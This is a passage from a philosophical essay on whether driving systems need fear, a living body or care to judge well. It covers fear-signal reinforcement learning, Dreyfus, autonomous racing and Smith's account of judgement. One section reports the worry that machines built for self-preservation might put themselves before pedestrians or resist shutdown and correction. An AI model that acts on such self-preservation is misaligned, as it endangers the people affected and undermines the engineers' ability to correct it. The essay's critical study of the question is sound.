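SAGE drove only about 5% slower than the ordinary agent, so its lower collision rate isn't simply due to driving slowly. But during training it had help from an expert, another agent that had already learned the task. The agent built by He and colleagues had a fear signal but no expert. Its results suggest that a fear signal is useful without an expert, although the agent also differed from the ordinary one in other ways.

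In experiments, a small wheeled robot had to reach a goal past fixed and moving obstacles, and it made 80 runs with each method. The ordinary agent succeeded in 47 runs, an agent that learned from human guidance without a fear signal in 70, and SAGE in all 80. The expert's help may therefore account for much of SAGE's advantage. The robot travelled at less than half a metre per second, slower than walking pace, so these results provide little evidence of how the methods would perform in emergencies at 50 km/h.

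In another test, similar to the example of the child and the van, a pedestrian stepped out from in front of a parked truck, which was a new situation for the agents. The ordinary agent still had collisions after long training. SAGE drove cautiously at first, then learned to pass faster while keeping its safety margin. SAGE's expert had learned from people's driving and corrections, so human judgement again played a part. Demonstrations also helped in Ma and colleagues' simulations.

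The researchers also moved agents to a new route after 1,000 practice drives and added fire engines, ambulances and other special vehicles. SAGE's fear signal rose, and the expert took over more often. SAGE's driving got worse, but by less than the other agents' driving did. However, the expert had already trained on the new route, and there may be no expert trained for an event that nobody has foreseen.

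The fear signal could also stay low in just such a case. Hu and colleagues intend σ̂ to reflect gaps in what the world model has learned, but they calculate it as the average of the spreads that the individual networks predict, which measures noise better than lack of data. If one network confidently predicts that the man on stilts will stay put and another confidently predicts that he will step out, both spreads are small and so is σ̂, even though the networks disagree. Hu and colleagues also warn that the signal may be wrong in highly unusual scenes or when sensors fail.

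*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used the same weighted sum but called it "potential risk", so the word "fear" adds nothing to the calculation. Unlike SAGE, the method included disagreement between the networks in the uncertainty term. In the paper's simulations, its average collision rate was 4%, compared with 7% for He and colleagues' fear-inspired agent and 12% for an ordinary one. The method also predicted how other drivers would react, which may explain part of the difference. The fear-inspired agent was most useful in difficult conditions. It completed 85% of drives on a long mixed route, compared with 72% for the ordinary agent, but at one simple junction in light traffic it completed 96%, compared with 99%.

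A defender of premise 6 could fairly say that these engineers have built a risk estimate and given it a misleading name. But under that premise, machines also lack any equivalent that serves the same function as fear. In simulators and on slow robots, a risk estimate does much of what fear is supposed to do for a driver. It warns of harm before it occurs and makes the system more cautious when the outcome is uncertain, even if the system has nothing to lose.

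### A network that depends on what it classifies

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to build a system that has something to lose. Damasio is the neurologist who proposed somatic markers. The researchers object that earlier "homeostatic" machines were only instructed to keep certain numbers within a range, and that the machines' actions could not affect how well they worked.

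Their network classifies images of handwritten digits. Like other networks, it has a learning rate, which determines how much its connections change after each example. If the rate is too low, the network adapts slowly when the task changes. If it is too high, each new example overwrites too much of what the network learned before. In this design, the digits 5 to 9 raise the learning rate and the digits 0 to 4 lower it. The network can "ingest" a digit, which changes the rate, or reject it. The published outline of the algorithm has these steps:

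1. The network predicts which digit an image shows. The program stores the image with its correct label and keeps the latest 100.
2. At every 100th image, the program considers a change in the learning rate. If the predicted digit is 5 or more, the possible change is a small rise, and otherwise it is a small fall. The rate starts at 0.005 and changes by 0.0005 at a time.
3. The program simulates training on the stored images at the changed rate and at the current rate, and compares how accurately the network would then classify them.
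4. If the changed rate gives higher accuracy, the program adopts it. Otherwise the rate stays the same.
5. The network learns from the current image at the chosen rate.

To test the network, the researchers swapped labels as it learned. After a swap, for example, every image of a 0 might be labelled "nine" and every image of a 9 "zero". The effects on the learning rate followed the new labels. The researchers made up to 500 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images), or about one every 100 images.

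At 500 swaps per epoch, a network with a fixed learning rate fell to nearly chance accuracy, about 10% for ten digits, while the homeostatic network continued to learn. The homeostatic network was slightly less accurate than the fixed-rate network with no swaps, and stayed close behind it up to about 10 swaps per epoch. A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, performed very unevenly, so a badly chosen rate can seriously harm performance. When periods of frequent and infrequent swaps alternated, the homeostatic network quickly raised its learning rate during frequent swaps but did not lower it again afterwards, which may explain its relatively poor performance in the later calm periods.

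A label swap is like a British driver's first trip to France, where the roads look familiar but the right response has changed. It is much less like meeting a diesel spill or a child behind a van. The researchers note that their network never had to learn from a new kind of image. It also received the correct label after every image, whereas a driver may learn the right response to an emergency only after a crash.

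It is also doubtful that the stake explains the result. Unlike the fixed-rate network, the homeostatic network could adapt its learning rate to the frequency of swaps. Existing methods, such as the widely used optimiser Adam, also adapt the size of each learning step. Man and colleagues say they did not compare their network with Adam and used only two sets of small, simple images, one of digits and one of clothing. They argue that methods relying on past learning steps are poorly suited to a changing task. The most informative comparison would be with a network that tests learning rates on stored images in the same way, but without the digits affecting it. That network might do even better, since it could try both raising and lowering the rate each time.

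The published outline also gives the network less of a stake than the description suggests. Suppose the network mistakes a 3 for an 8. A 3 should lower the learning rate, but the program in the outline goes by the predicted digit, so it tests a higher rate in simulated training and adopts it if the results favour it. The mistake therefore affects only which change the program tests. If the full program works the same way, misreading a digit does the network hardly any harm, though a poor choice of learning rate can harm it.

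The experiment is still a useful test of premise 6, because it shows that engineers can make a machine's ability to learn depend on what the machine does. It does not show that this dependence improves learning, and the machine only sorts pictures.

### From vulnerability to care

Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, make a much broader case for giving machines a stake in their own functioning, because they trace both robustness and care to vulnerability and mortality. An agent is vulnerable if events can damage its sensors, its means of acting or the process by which it chooses. It is mortal if it can enter a state from which it can never recover, so a simulated car that restarts after a crash is not mortal.

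The argument begins with the claim that a mortal agent must work to keep itself functioning. It can't foresee every threat, so its best long-term strategy is to keep many options open. The researchers measure this with empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. Suppose a car on an open road can brake, continue, steer left or steer right, and each action reliably leads to a different result. The car has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a wall and a lorry leave room only to brake or continue, it has 1 bit. A wrecked car has none, because nothing it does affects what happens next.

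The agent needs to understand cause and effect to keep its options open, because this knowledge remains useful when its surroundings change. It also has to take account of others, because they can increase or reduce its options. Cooperation often gives everyone more options than conflict does. The researchers add that a vulnerable agent cannot fully control even itself, so it has no sharp boundary between itself and others. It may come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself and protect the partner's options along with its own.

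The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| A mortal agent needs a drive to keep itself working | Argument |
| Over long periods, it does best by keeping its options open | Argument, with indirect support from simulations |
| Keeping options open requires causal knowledge that carries over to new situations | Argument |
| Such an agent can come to care for others | Simulations, in which care did not arise from self-preservation alone |

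The indirect support comes from simulated agents that other researchers designed to make their future actions and states as varied as possible. These agents avoided death without a separate reward for survival, and went straight for food when their energy was low. This shows that an agent built to keep its options open will try to survive, but the argument depends on the converse, that an agent built to survive will learn to keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite simulations in which agents that used information about their internal state to choose between behaviours did better than ordinary agents, especially in complex surroundings. This suggests that such information is useful, but it doesn't show that mortality is useful.

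*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) is the most direct test of whether machines with a stake in their own functioning will also care for others. Its simulated agents were motivated to keep their own internal state within range. Agents that could only observe a partner's internal state did not help. They helped only when the researchers coupled the two states, so that the partner's trouble disturbed the agent's own balance. Helping also developed as agents learned to read a partner's condition from its outward expressions. The study concludes that self-regulating agents need an additional mechanism like this before they will help others.

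Christov-Moore and colleagues discuss this result and accept that extending the self to include others "appears to facilitate" care. They also cite a simulation in which an agent reduced its own freedom to let a pet move more, although nobody had given it the goal of helping. But the designers had included the pet's states in the agent's representation, so the pet's freedom presumably counted towards the variety the agent acted to increase. In both cases, the designers had linked the other's condition to the agent's own goal. A defender of the argument can answer that care develops only when agents depend on each other for a long time, and that these simulations may have been too simple to show it.

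### Self-preservation at others' expense

Even if that answer is right, it doesn't help a pedestrian. A car's future options hardly depend on those of a stranger crossing the road, and hitting a person does a car far less damage than hitting a wall. Suppose a car that protects only itself must either brake and hit a child or steer into a wall. Braking does 5 units of damage to the car and 100 units of harm to the child, while steering into the wall does 40 units of damage to the car and harms no one. The car will brake because that damages it less, and a driver guided only by self-preservation would do the same.

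Coupling the car's stake to the child's safety changes the result if the coupling is strong enough. If the car minimises its own damage (5 for hitting the child, 40 for hitting the wall) plus *k* times the harm to the child (100 if hit), it chooses the wall when 5 + 100*k* is greater than 40, or when *k* is above 0.35. The engineers still have to choose *k*, and they could put the same penalty for harming a child into a system with no stake in its own functioning. If the system does have a stake, they must also make sure that the penalty for damage to itself never outweighs the penalty for harming the child.

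Man and colleagues recognise this danger, asking "what could possibly go wrong?" with robots optimised for self-preservation. They mention a proposal to give such machines more feelings so that they can understand the interests of others. The coupling experiment suggests that understanding would not be enough, because agents that could observe a partner's condition did nothing about it until it affected their own.

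Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. But they argue that a powerful machine with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable machine that shares some human priorities may be easier to correct. They have not tested either claim. A current planner that only chooses paths has no obvious means of resisting a software update. But Waymo has had to change how its cars behave near school buses and closed construction zones, and a system that treated such a change as a threat to itself would be one more hazard for its engineers to control.

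## Whether skilled driving needs a living body

A driver who takes a wet bend too fast often feels the mistake through the seat before thinking about it. Premise 4, that the skill of a living body guides human judgement, draws on experiences like this. Whether a machine can have the same kind of skill depends on what "body" means.

In the weakest sense, anything that can sense and act on the world has a body, including a driving system with cameras and control of a car's brakes and steering. In a stronger sense, something is embodied if its skills depend on the particular body it has, and driving systems arguably qualify here too. Suppose a network has learned when to brake in a car that slows at 7 m/s². A lorry that slows at only 5 m/s² needs 19.3 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 13.8, so the same network would overshoot by 5.5 metres until it was retrained. In the strongest sense,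 something is embodied only if it is alive and has to keep itself going by eating, breathing and repairing its own tissues, which no driving system does. Premise 4 therefore separates people from machines only if being alive adds something to driving skill that sensors, brakes and training can't supply.

### From rules to skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, developed an influential account of how people become skilled. They set it out in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980), as part of research funded by the US Air Force. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates the stages with examples from driving.

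| Stage | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Changes into second gear when the speedometer reaches 10 |
| Advanced beginner | Also listens to the engine, and changes up when it sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | On a motorway exit, decides that speed is what matters, then works out whether and how to slow down |
| Proficient | Feels at once that the car is too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide between braking and easing off |
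| Expert | Lifts off and brakes by the right amount without comparing alternatives |

The novice's rule soon fails, since a car will stall if the driver changes up too early on a hill. By the competent stage, drivers notice so much that they have to choose what to attend to, and no rule makes this choice for them. They feel responsible for the result, relieved to get round the bend and shaken if the car begins to skid. Stuart Dreyfus thinks this involvement turns competence into expertise. The feelings strengthen whichever ways of seeing a situation worked and weaken those that didn't, until the driver no longer needs rules. Besides feeling bad about a skid, learners have to take responsibility for their choices and go over them afterwards. Dreyfus thinks a computer can't do this, and quotes Haugeland's remark that chess machines do not "give a damn" about winning.

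His evidence that involvement is necessary comes from Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which those who stayed detached stopped improving. That finding is about people, not machines, and even in people, trainees may lose interest because they aren't improving.

The model fits much of what good drivers do before an emergency. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) describe a driver who learns to spot somebody texting at the wheel by their tilted head and swerving car, and keeps back. They also point out how much a novice already knows. No instructor has to explain that a mirror shows what is behind the car, or how to tell a lorry from a motorcycle.

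But the model does little to support premise 4 when events are unforeseen. Stuart Dreyfus accepts that experts calculate in unfamiliar situations, and Rousse and Dreyfus add that novelty can make experienced people perform as they did at an earlier stage. Expert intuition is a skill for situations that resemble past ones. Rousse and Dreyfus say that experts also deliberate without calculating, by reconsidering how they see the situation, but a driver has hardly any time for that once a child is in the road.

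It is also unclear how much of this skill depends on the body. One of Stuart Dreyfus's main examples is Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, who played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read out to him at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The experiment suggests that Kaplan wasn't working out his moves step by step, but chess makes few demands on the body, and computers, which have no living body, have beaten the best human players for decades.

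The Dreyfus brothers contrasted people with programs that follow written rules, and a learned network resembles their novice much less than those programs do. According to Stuart Dreyfus, an expert's brain has gradually divided situations into finer and finer classes, each with its own response. Training does something similar to a network. Some learning programs store their past attempts and train on them repeatedly, which is a little like a person going over their mistakes. These programs need failures to learn from, although as far as anyone can tell they don't need to feel remorse about them.

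### Heideggerian AI

Hubert Dreyfus's further objection applies to more than written rules. He drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people mostly deal with things by using them, without first forming a mental picture of them. A driver who wants to slow down presses the brake without thinking about the pedal. From the 1980s some researchers tried to build machines on this principle, in work that became known as Heideggerian AI. Rodney Brooks built robots that responded directly to their sensors, without an internal model of the world. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote a program that played a video game by linking each kind of object to a response.

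In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Hubert Dreyfus (2007) argued that these machines had avoided the hard problem of recognising what is relevant when the situation changes. Brooks's robots reacted to a fixed set of features, and Agre and Chapman's program did not learn. On a street, a ball rolling into the road matters because a child may be running after it, while the colour of the parked cars almost never matters. A driver who had to check every fact for relevance would never finish. Dreyfus saw promise in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's theory that each experience changes the brain's overall patterns of activity, so that an animal perceives things as already significant. But he concluded that a machine could share our sense of what is relevant only if it included a model of a body very like ours, with its needs, pleasures and pains.

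Dreyfus was right that it is hard to work out what is relevant. The driving models that Chembu and colleagues tested were often wrong about which objects in a scene affected what the car should do. Dreyfus's claim that judging relevance takes a body like ours is less convincing, at least for driving. Hunger and pain don't explain why a red light matters, since that is a convention. A driving system only has to pick out what affects safe driving, not everything that people find significant, and training can in principle teach it that a ball in the road is often followed by a child. His argument is more persuasive for events that nobody has foreseen, because almost anything could be relevant. Even then, a driver may just need broad knowledge of how the world works, and Dreyfus doesn't prove that only a body like ours can provide it.

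### Living things and points of view

Defenders of the enactive view, including the philosophers Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson, think life matters for a different reason. They hold that only a system that produces and maintains itself has a point of view from which things can be good or bad. Thompson's example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is a molecule that counts as food only because some organism needs it.

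Di Paolo added in 2005 that self-maintenance alone is not enough. An organism is either alive or dead, so survival by itself doesn't make one living state better than another. The organism must also be able to tell when it is nearing the limit of what it can survive, and act before it gets there. In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied these ideas to AI, arguing that connecting a robot's sensors to its motors doesn't give it a perspective of its own, because its designers supplied its goals and its existence doesn't depend on achieving them.

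An electric car that drives to a charging point when its battery is low resembles the bacterium less than it may seem to, because a flat battery doesn't make the car fall apart and a full one doesn't let it build new parts. Machines whose behaviour affects their own ability to function, such as the digit-classifying network of Man and colleagues, are closer to the bacterium, but they don't produce or repair themselves.

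Functionalists reply that a skill or a belief is whatever plays the right role between what a system takes in and what it does. On this view, if a driving system registers that its tyres are losing grip, eases off and learns to enter the next bend more slowly, it has the skill, whatever it is made of. An enactivist can grant all this and still deny that sliding off the road is bad *for the system*. Driving tests cannot settle whether anything is at stake for the system, but they can test skill, which is what premise 4 is about.

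### Sophy, a champion in a game

Motor racing is a good test, because racing drivers work at the limit of grip, with strong forces on their bodies and a real chance of injury. If one ignores the air pressing the car down, the highest speed at which a car can take a bend is

v = √(μgr)

where *r* is the radius of the bend, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the grip between tyres and road. With a radius of 50 metres and μ = 1, the limit is about 80 km/h. If the tyres are cold and μ is only 0.7, it is about 67 km/h, and a driver who enters the bend at 75 km/h slides off. Racing drivers try to stay just below the limit although nobody tells them the value of μ.

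Gran Turismo Sophy, the first well-known machine champion, raced only in a simulator. Sony's researchers built it to play the racing game *Gran Turismo Sport*. It received the positions and speeds of the cars and a map of the track directly from the game, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. Scientific American's *AI Outraces Human Champs at the Video Game Gran Turismo* (2022) reports that the researchers rewarded it for behaviour such as staying on the track, keeping control of the car and respecting racing etiquette, and let it learn to drive by trial and error. They trained a separate version for each combination of car and track. In July 2021, champion players of the game had the higher team score in their first contest against Sophy. In October, Sophy won both individually and as a team, and set the fastest laps.

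Sophy's success counts against Stuart Dreyfus's claim that learning without rules requires deeply felt reward or remorse. Sophy also drove differently from people. Emily Jones, a former Gran Turismo world finalist who raced against it, thought she could probably drive some of its racing lines once but would never try them in a race.

Yet Sophy is a poor test of whether a living body helps, because the game removed most of what such a body could contribute. The human players felt no cornering forces, could not get hurt, and steered by little more than the picture, the sound and the feel of the controls.

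### Full-size racing cars

In the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), full-size cars race with nobody inside. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues, 2026) describes the cars as modified single-seaters with three lidars, four radars and seven cameras. They also have a sensor that measures acceleration, which is roughly what a driver feels through the seat.

Autonomous cars have quickly narrowed the gap to human drivers. In 2024, the league's first season, the best autonomous car was 10 seconds a lap slower than Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula 1 driver. Tarmac Life's *Phew, man still better than machine in A2RL Autonomous racing* describes how, in the second season, the car from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) won the final against other driverless cars and then faced Kvyat in a separate contest. Kvyat's best lap took 57.57 seconds and the car's took 59.15,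 a gap of under 3%. The gap also shrank in a German student competition where cars lap two small circles at the limit of grip. Amaritei and colleagues calculate that the three best automated cars were on average 70% slower than the three best human-driven ones in 2019, but only 6.6% slower in 2025. In September 2026, however, Maher's *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* still put autonomous racing cars "just a few seconds off human pace".

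Amaritei and colleagues note that an autonomous racer doesn't have to cope with G-forces, fatigue or, "to some extent", risk. On this view a living body is mostly a handicap in racing, yet Kvyat was still faster. They suggest that experienced drivers use subtle cues, such as the feel of the car, and a learned sense of how uncertain things are. If so, skills shaped by a particular body do help, which is the more plausible version of premise 4. But these cues reach the driver as forces, vibrations and sounds, all of which sensors can measure, and the lap times are no evidence that a driver must be alive to use them.

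Engineers' caution may also explain part of the gap, because some teams give up speed before their software makes any decision. Amaritei and colleagues report that many teams in a British student competition follow the middle of the track to avoid hitting cones, although the racing line could cut the lap time by nearly 10%.

A driverless A2RL car also spun and crashed at Suzuka, Japan, in November 2024 while warming up for a demonstration against Kvyat, apparently because its tyres were too cold. Human racing drivers spin on cold tyres too, so the accident is weak evidence of a difference in kind. It shows that a car can measure its own acceleration very precisely and still overestimate the grip it is about to have.

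### Racing against others

Driving fast alone is easier for these systems than driving among rivals. *A2RL Vmax* (2026) describes a competition with a time trial, a contest in which two cars try to overtake each other, and an eight-lap race with four cars. In *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge*, Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues (2026) present the software TUM used to win the league's first event and say it emulates human driving. In that first season, according to Amaritei and colleagues, some cars stopped on the track when they came close to another car, and those behind queued because they couldn't overtake.

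By the second season the cars could overtake. Tarmac Life reports that in the final, a car from the Italian team Unimore passed TUM's for the lead within two laps, but later hit a slower car while lapping it. Unimore's team principal, who was not a neutral judge, said that a human driver could not have avoided the collision either.

The third season included a race at Imola, in Italy, on 5 September 2026. The five teams used identical cars, so only the software differed (A2RL, 2026). TUM's car dropped out before the start, and only two of the five cars finished. According to *A2RL’s first international race brings autonomous thrills to legendary circuit*, Unimore's car was leading when a sensor failure left it effectively blind, and its safety software brought it to a quick stop. PoliMOVE's car, in second place, was following too closely to swerve and ran into it. WAM's *UAE’s Kinetiz wins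 A2RL’s first international autonomous car race in Italy* (2026) adds that PoliMOVE had been within a second of the leader from the start. At 200 km/h, a one-second gap is 56 metres, and a car that takes 0.3 seconds to respond travels 17 metres before it begins to brake. A human driver that close might well have crashed too.

These races don't show machines taking more risks because they can't be hurt. Amaritei and colleagues say that current systems generally don't model risk explicitly, and that they keep a safe distance from an approaching human-driven car, which lets a human rival take the better line. But they expect that a driver that can't be hurt could attempt riskier manoeuvres than a person would. To make races between humans and machines fair, they suggest a training penalty that grows with the force of a possible crash. It would work much like the crash penalty in Hu and colleagues'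 fear-based method, but its purpose would be to remove an advantage. If they are right, having nothing at stake can make a machine drive less safely, but engineers can correct this by changing the reward.

### What a circuit leaves out

Racing involves one sort of extreme uncertainty, because drivers don't know exactly how much grip they have or what a rival will do, and they have very little time. Autonomous cars now handle uncertain grip nearly as well as a professional driver, but they handle rivals much less reliably. Controlling a car with a high level of skill therefore doesn't require being alive.

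A circuit, however, presents far fewer kinds of situation than a street. Before the race at Imola, the teams received a digital copy of the track to practise on and had ten days of testing. The cars met no oncoming traffic, junctions or pedestrians. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer at Berkeley, made a similar objection to Sophy in Scientific American, noting that the game has no cyclists, no animals and nothing that falls off lorries. Gan and Labi (2026), in *High-Speed Driverless Racing*, are more optimistic about the value of racing, because engineers can use it to try out situations too dangerous for public roads. But they warn that differences between racetracks and roads, and between racing cars and ordinary ones, limit how far the lessons carry over. Engineers can also stage only the situations they have thought of.

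The collision at Imola came closest to testing the cars with something unexpected, but the engineers had foreseen that sensors might fail and had programmed the car to stop if they did. It stopped with another car less than a second behind. A human driver who suddenly couldn't see might have slowed more gradually and held the racing line from memory. Engineers could program a car to attempt the same using its stored map and acceleration sensor, but they would have to think of it before the race.

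## Whether good judgement requires caring about the outcome

According to premise 5, care guides human judgement. Care fits the example of the child and the van better than fear or bodily skill does, because neither explains why a stranger's child is worth braking for.

Nearly everyone accepts that care influences how people drive, but it is harder to say whether good judgement requires it. Some philosophers hold that nothing counts as judgement unless the outcome matters to the one who judges. If they are right, a driving system doesn't exercise judgement however well it drives, and conclusion A follows because the system has no stake in the outcome. Conclusion B, that machines are less fit for safety-critical control, also requires that a system without care will choose worse. Most arguments for premise 5 support the claim that judgement requires care much better than the claim that a system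 without care will choose worse.

### Giving a damn

John Haugeland's remark that computers "don't give a damn" goes back to "Understanding Natural Language", his 1979 essay on what a machine would need to speak English. Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* retell one of his examples. A friend of his kept a pet rat that followed her around campus. When a dog frightened it, it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled out the rat, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and some to "bashful", and a translator who doesn't see that she was embarrassed may choose the wrong one.

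Haugeland's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand what people say and do, one often has to grasp what is at stake for them, such as embarrassment, guilt or loss.
2. Only a being with a sense of self, which such experiences can damage or enlarge, can grasp this.
3. Computers have no sense of self.
4. So computers can't fully understand what people say and do.

In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) interprets "giving a damn" as care and the capacity to take responsibility, and applies the argument to today's language models.

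Haugeland's argument is about language, but it can be adapted to driving. Suppose a man on the pavement suddenly sees his small daughter on the other side of the street. A driver who knows what he must be feeling expects him to run across without looking. On Haugeland's view, a driving system can't know what the man is feeling in the way the driver does.

The weak point is the second premise. Haugeland proposed testing whether a machine understands a text by checking whether the text enables it to answer the questions a competent person could answer after reading it. Current language models can usually explain why the woman was embarrassed and choose a suitable German word. Either they understand the story without having a self, or they pass the test without understanding. Haugeland's supporters will choose the second, but then the understanding they have in mind makes no difference to the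 answers. The car needs to predict that the father in the road will run, and prediction software could learn to do that from recordings of parents and children.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, would reply that language models are built on the achievements of human intelligence, because people wrote the text they learn from. On this view, the models draw on the understanding of people who did give a damn. That is probably true, and it suggests that the models may do badly where nobody has written anything useful. But knowledge learned from text protects the father just as well as knowledge from experience, if it is correct and the car uses it. The third premise may also stop being true. A reply in Epoché Magazine (2023) draws on Haugeland's own work to suggest that engineers might, with enough time, make computers give a damn.

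### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher strongly influenced by Haugeland, turned the remark into a general theory of what AI lacks. In a 2019 book, he distinguished reckoning from judgement. Reckoning is calculation with representations of the world, without commitment to whether they are accurate. Judgement, in words Mitchell quotes, is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By "dispassionate" Smith meant fair and open-minded, and he thought judgement still requires caring about the world.

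Smith's argument starts from the claim that the world doesn't come already divided into objects. People divide it up in ways that suit their projects, and any such division leaves something out. Someone who judges well therefore has to check their categories against the world and give them up when they don't fit. Smith argued that this takes more than the ability to tell right from wrong, because whoever is judging must also care about the difference. He concluded that present AI systems can only reckon, because nothing matters to them.

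The Tempe crash, in which Uber's software lost the woman's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, illustrates this well. A driver who wasn't sure what she was would still have tracked her as one solid object crossing the road, and might have slowed down because of the uncertainty. In Smith's terms, the software was committed to its categories but not to the woman. Yet Uber's engineers corrected this fault without making the system care about anything, and the correction gave it a small part of what Smith calls deference to the world.

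Smith's standard is also very hard for people to meet. Elliott Hauser, in his review *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, wishes Smith had discussed what happens when humans lack judgement, as when they think in racist or sexist categories. Smith also defines judgement as deliberative, so drivers mostly have to exercise it before an emergency, and the engineers who design a driving system can do the same.

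Even where judgement is needed, the harm from lacking it has to be weighed against the harm from other mistakes. Suppose that one traffic situation in 10,000 requires judgement, and that drivers handle 80% of these well and a driving system only 50%. In all other situations, suppose drivers make a mistake once in 1,000 and the system once in 2,000. Over 10,000 situations, drivers make about 10.2 mistakes and the system about 5.5. The system is still more dangerous if mistakes in situations that need judgement do more than about 17 times as much harm as other mistakes. Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning where they need judgement, but he gave no clear test for identifying those situations, and without one nobody can work out these figures for real roads.

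Smith recommended combining AI with human judgement. But a person capable of judgement may not be using it when it is needed, as the operator in Tempe showed.

### Moral knowledge and attention

Some defenders of premise 5 explain in more detail what care contributes. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita holds that high-stakes decisions require people to combine factual and moral judgements. After a large pile-up, for example, a hospital may have more casualties than its staff can treat at once. The doctors must judge how badly each patient is hurt and what each patient is owed, and revise both judgements as the situation changes. People learn to do this through years of living with others, which develops their empathy and their sense of how their actions affect people. DeVita argues that machines can't have such relationships and therefore lack the moral knowledge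 that comes from them.

DeVita has language models in mind and discusses medicine the most, but drivers use social knowledge too. They can tell that an old man halfway across the road won't be able to hurry, or that a cyclist who has just shouted at a bus may do something rash.

The obvious alternative is to train machines on people's moral judgements. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg have proposed this for choosing who receives a donated kidney. Researchers would survey people about which features of a patient matter, such as health or time on the waiting list, then correct the answers for bias and add ethical rules. DeVita objects that what people judge to be right may not be right, and that they will disagree about how much each feature should count. He adds that people choose differently when they know they are training a machine.

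The first two objections apply equally to a doctor. Social experience can teach prejudice as well as empathy, and a doctor's decision doesn't settle how much age should count against time on the waiting list. DeVita also doesn't show that relationships are the only source of the knowledge people get from them. He contends that the mixture of facts and norms is too complex to compute, but his main support is that he can't see how to represent it. His argument is strongest for work such as counselling someone in distress, where the relationship is part of the help. A driver and a pedestrian rarely have a relationship, and the pedestrian mainly needs the driver to notice them and leave enough room.

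*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) is mainly about noticing. Parks draws on the ethics of care, a branch of feminist philosophy that starts from the fact that everyone depends on others. He takes four phases of care from the political theorist Joan Tronto: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and responding to how the person receives the help. He argues that moral failures often begin with inattention, and that a computer can detect an object without anyone attending to a person. He says the sensors in Tempe detected the woman, but nobody noticed a vulnerable human being. He concludes that AI should extend human care rather than replace it, for example by alerting a drowsy driver to an unlit cyclist.

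The four phases are a useful checklist because something can go wrong in each even if the others go well. But the Tempe crash is hard to use as an argument for keeping a person in charge. The only one in the car who could have cared about the woman was the operator, who wasn't paying attention, and better software would have noticed her without caring.

Caring about passengers can even distract a driver. In 2013, researchers at Monash University in Australia reported on a dozen families they had filmed in their own cars. Parents looked away from the road for an average of 3 minutes and 22 seconds in a 16-minute trip, about a fifth of the time, often to check on the children in the back. The sample is small, and looking away doesn't always lead to a crash, but these parents presumably cared a great deal about their children, and some of that care made them watch the road less. Care can also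 lead drivers to speed, as when they are anxious to reach a sick relative.

Parks's remedy for automated cars has a similar weakness. He suggests telling passengers in advance how the car will trade off risks and letting them choose a policy, such as "protect occupants" or "driver decides in real time". A driver can't decide in real time in an emergency that lasts a second. Choosing to protect the occupants shows care for them but moves risk onto pedestrians and cyclists, who, as Parks points out, often bear the risks of automated vehicles already.

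### Tracking what matters to others

If a driver and a driving system each braked for a child at the same moment and stopped at the same distance, the child's parents would probably be grateful to the driver but only relieved that the system worked. Their gratitude makes sense because the driver cared about their child, but that concern made no difference to where the car stopped. People can therefore value a decision because the person who made it cared, even if caring didn't make the decision any better.

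Parks complains that after the Tempe crash, neither the algorithm nor any Uber executive could apologise in person. An apology from somebody who feels nothing is worth little, so caring is essential when apologising, but it doesn't follow that the car needed to care about the outcome to avoid the crash.

The car needed to respond to the woman's safety. A smoke alarm responds to something vital to the people asleep upstairs without caring about anything. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard of this sort, the tracking condition, which requires an automated system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. One can test for this by changing a reason, for instance by adding a cyclist, and checking whether the car's behaviour changes appropriately.

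Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts which reasons a car should respond to. In one scenario, a car taking a passenger to an important meeting catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The passenger has a reason to overtake, the cyclist has a reason to want space, and the lines are there for safety. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule, and the researchers propose that a car may depart from strict compliance when the justification is good enough. A car that followed this proposal would weigh only other people's reasons.

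The tracking condition is the best answer to premise 5, but it also shows what is most plausible in the premise. Interviews with experts produce a list of reasons, which Suryana and colleagues grouped into 13 categories. People who care about a cyclist respond to anything that bears on the cyclist's welfare rather than working from a list. They respond even to things they have never considered before, such as a scarf trailing close to the back wheel. Care in this sense is open-ended, and it would be most valuable when something happens that nobody has foreseen.

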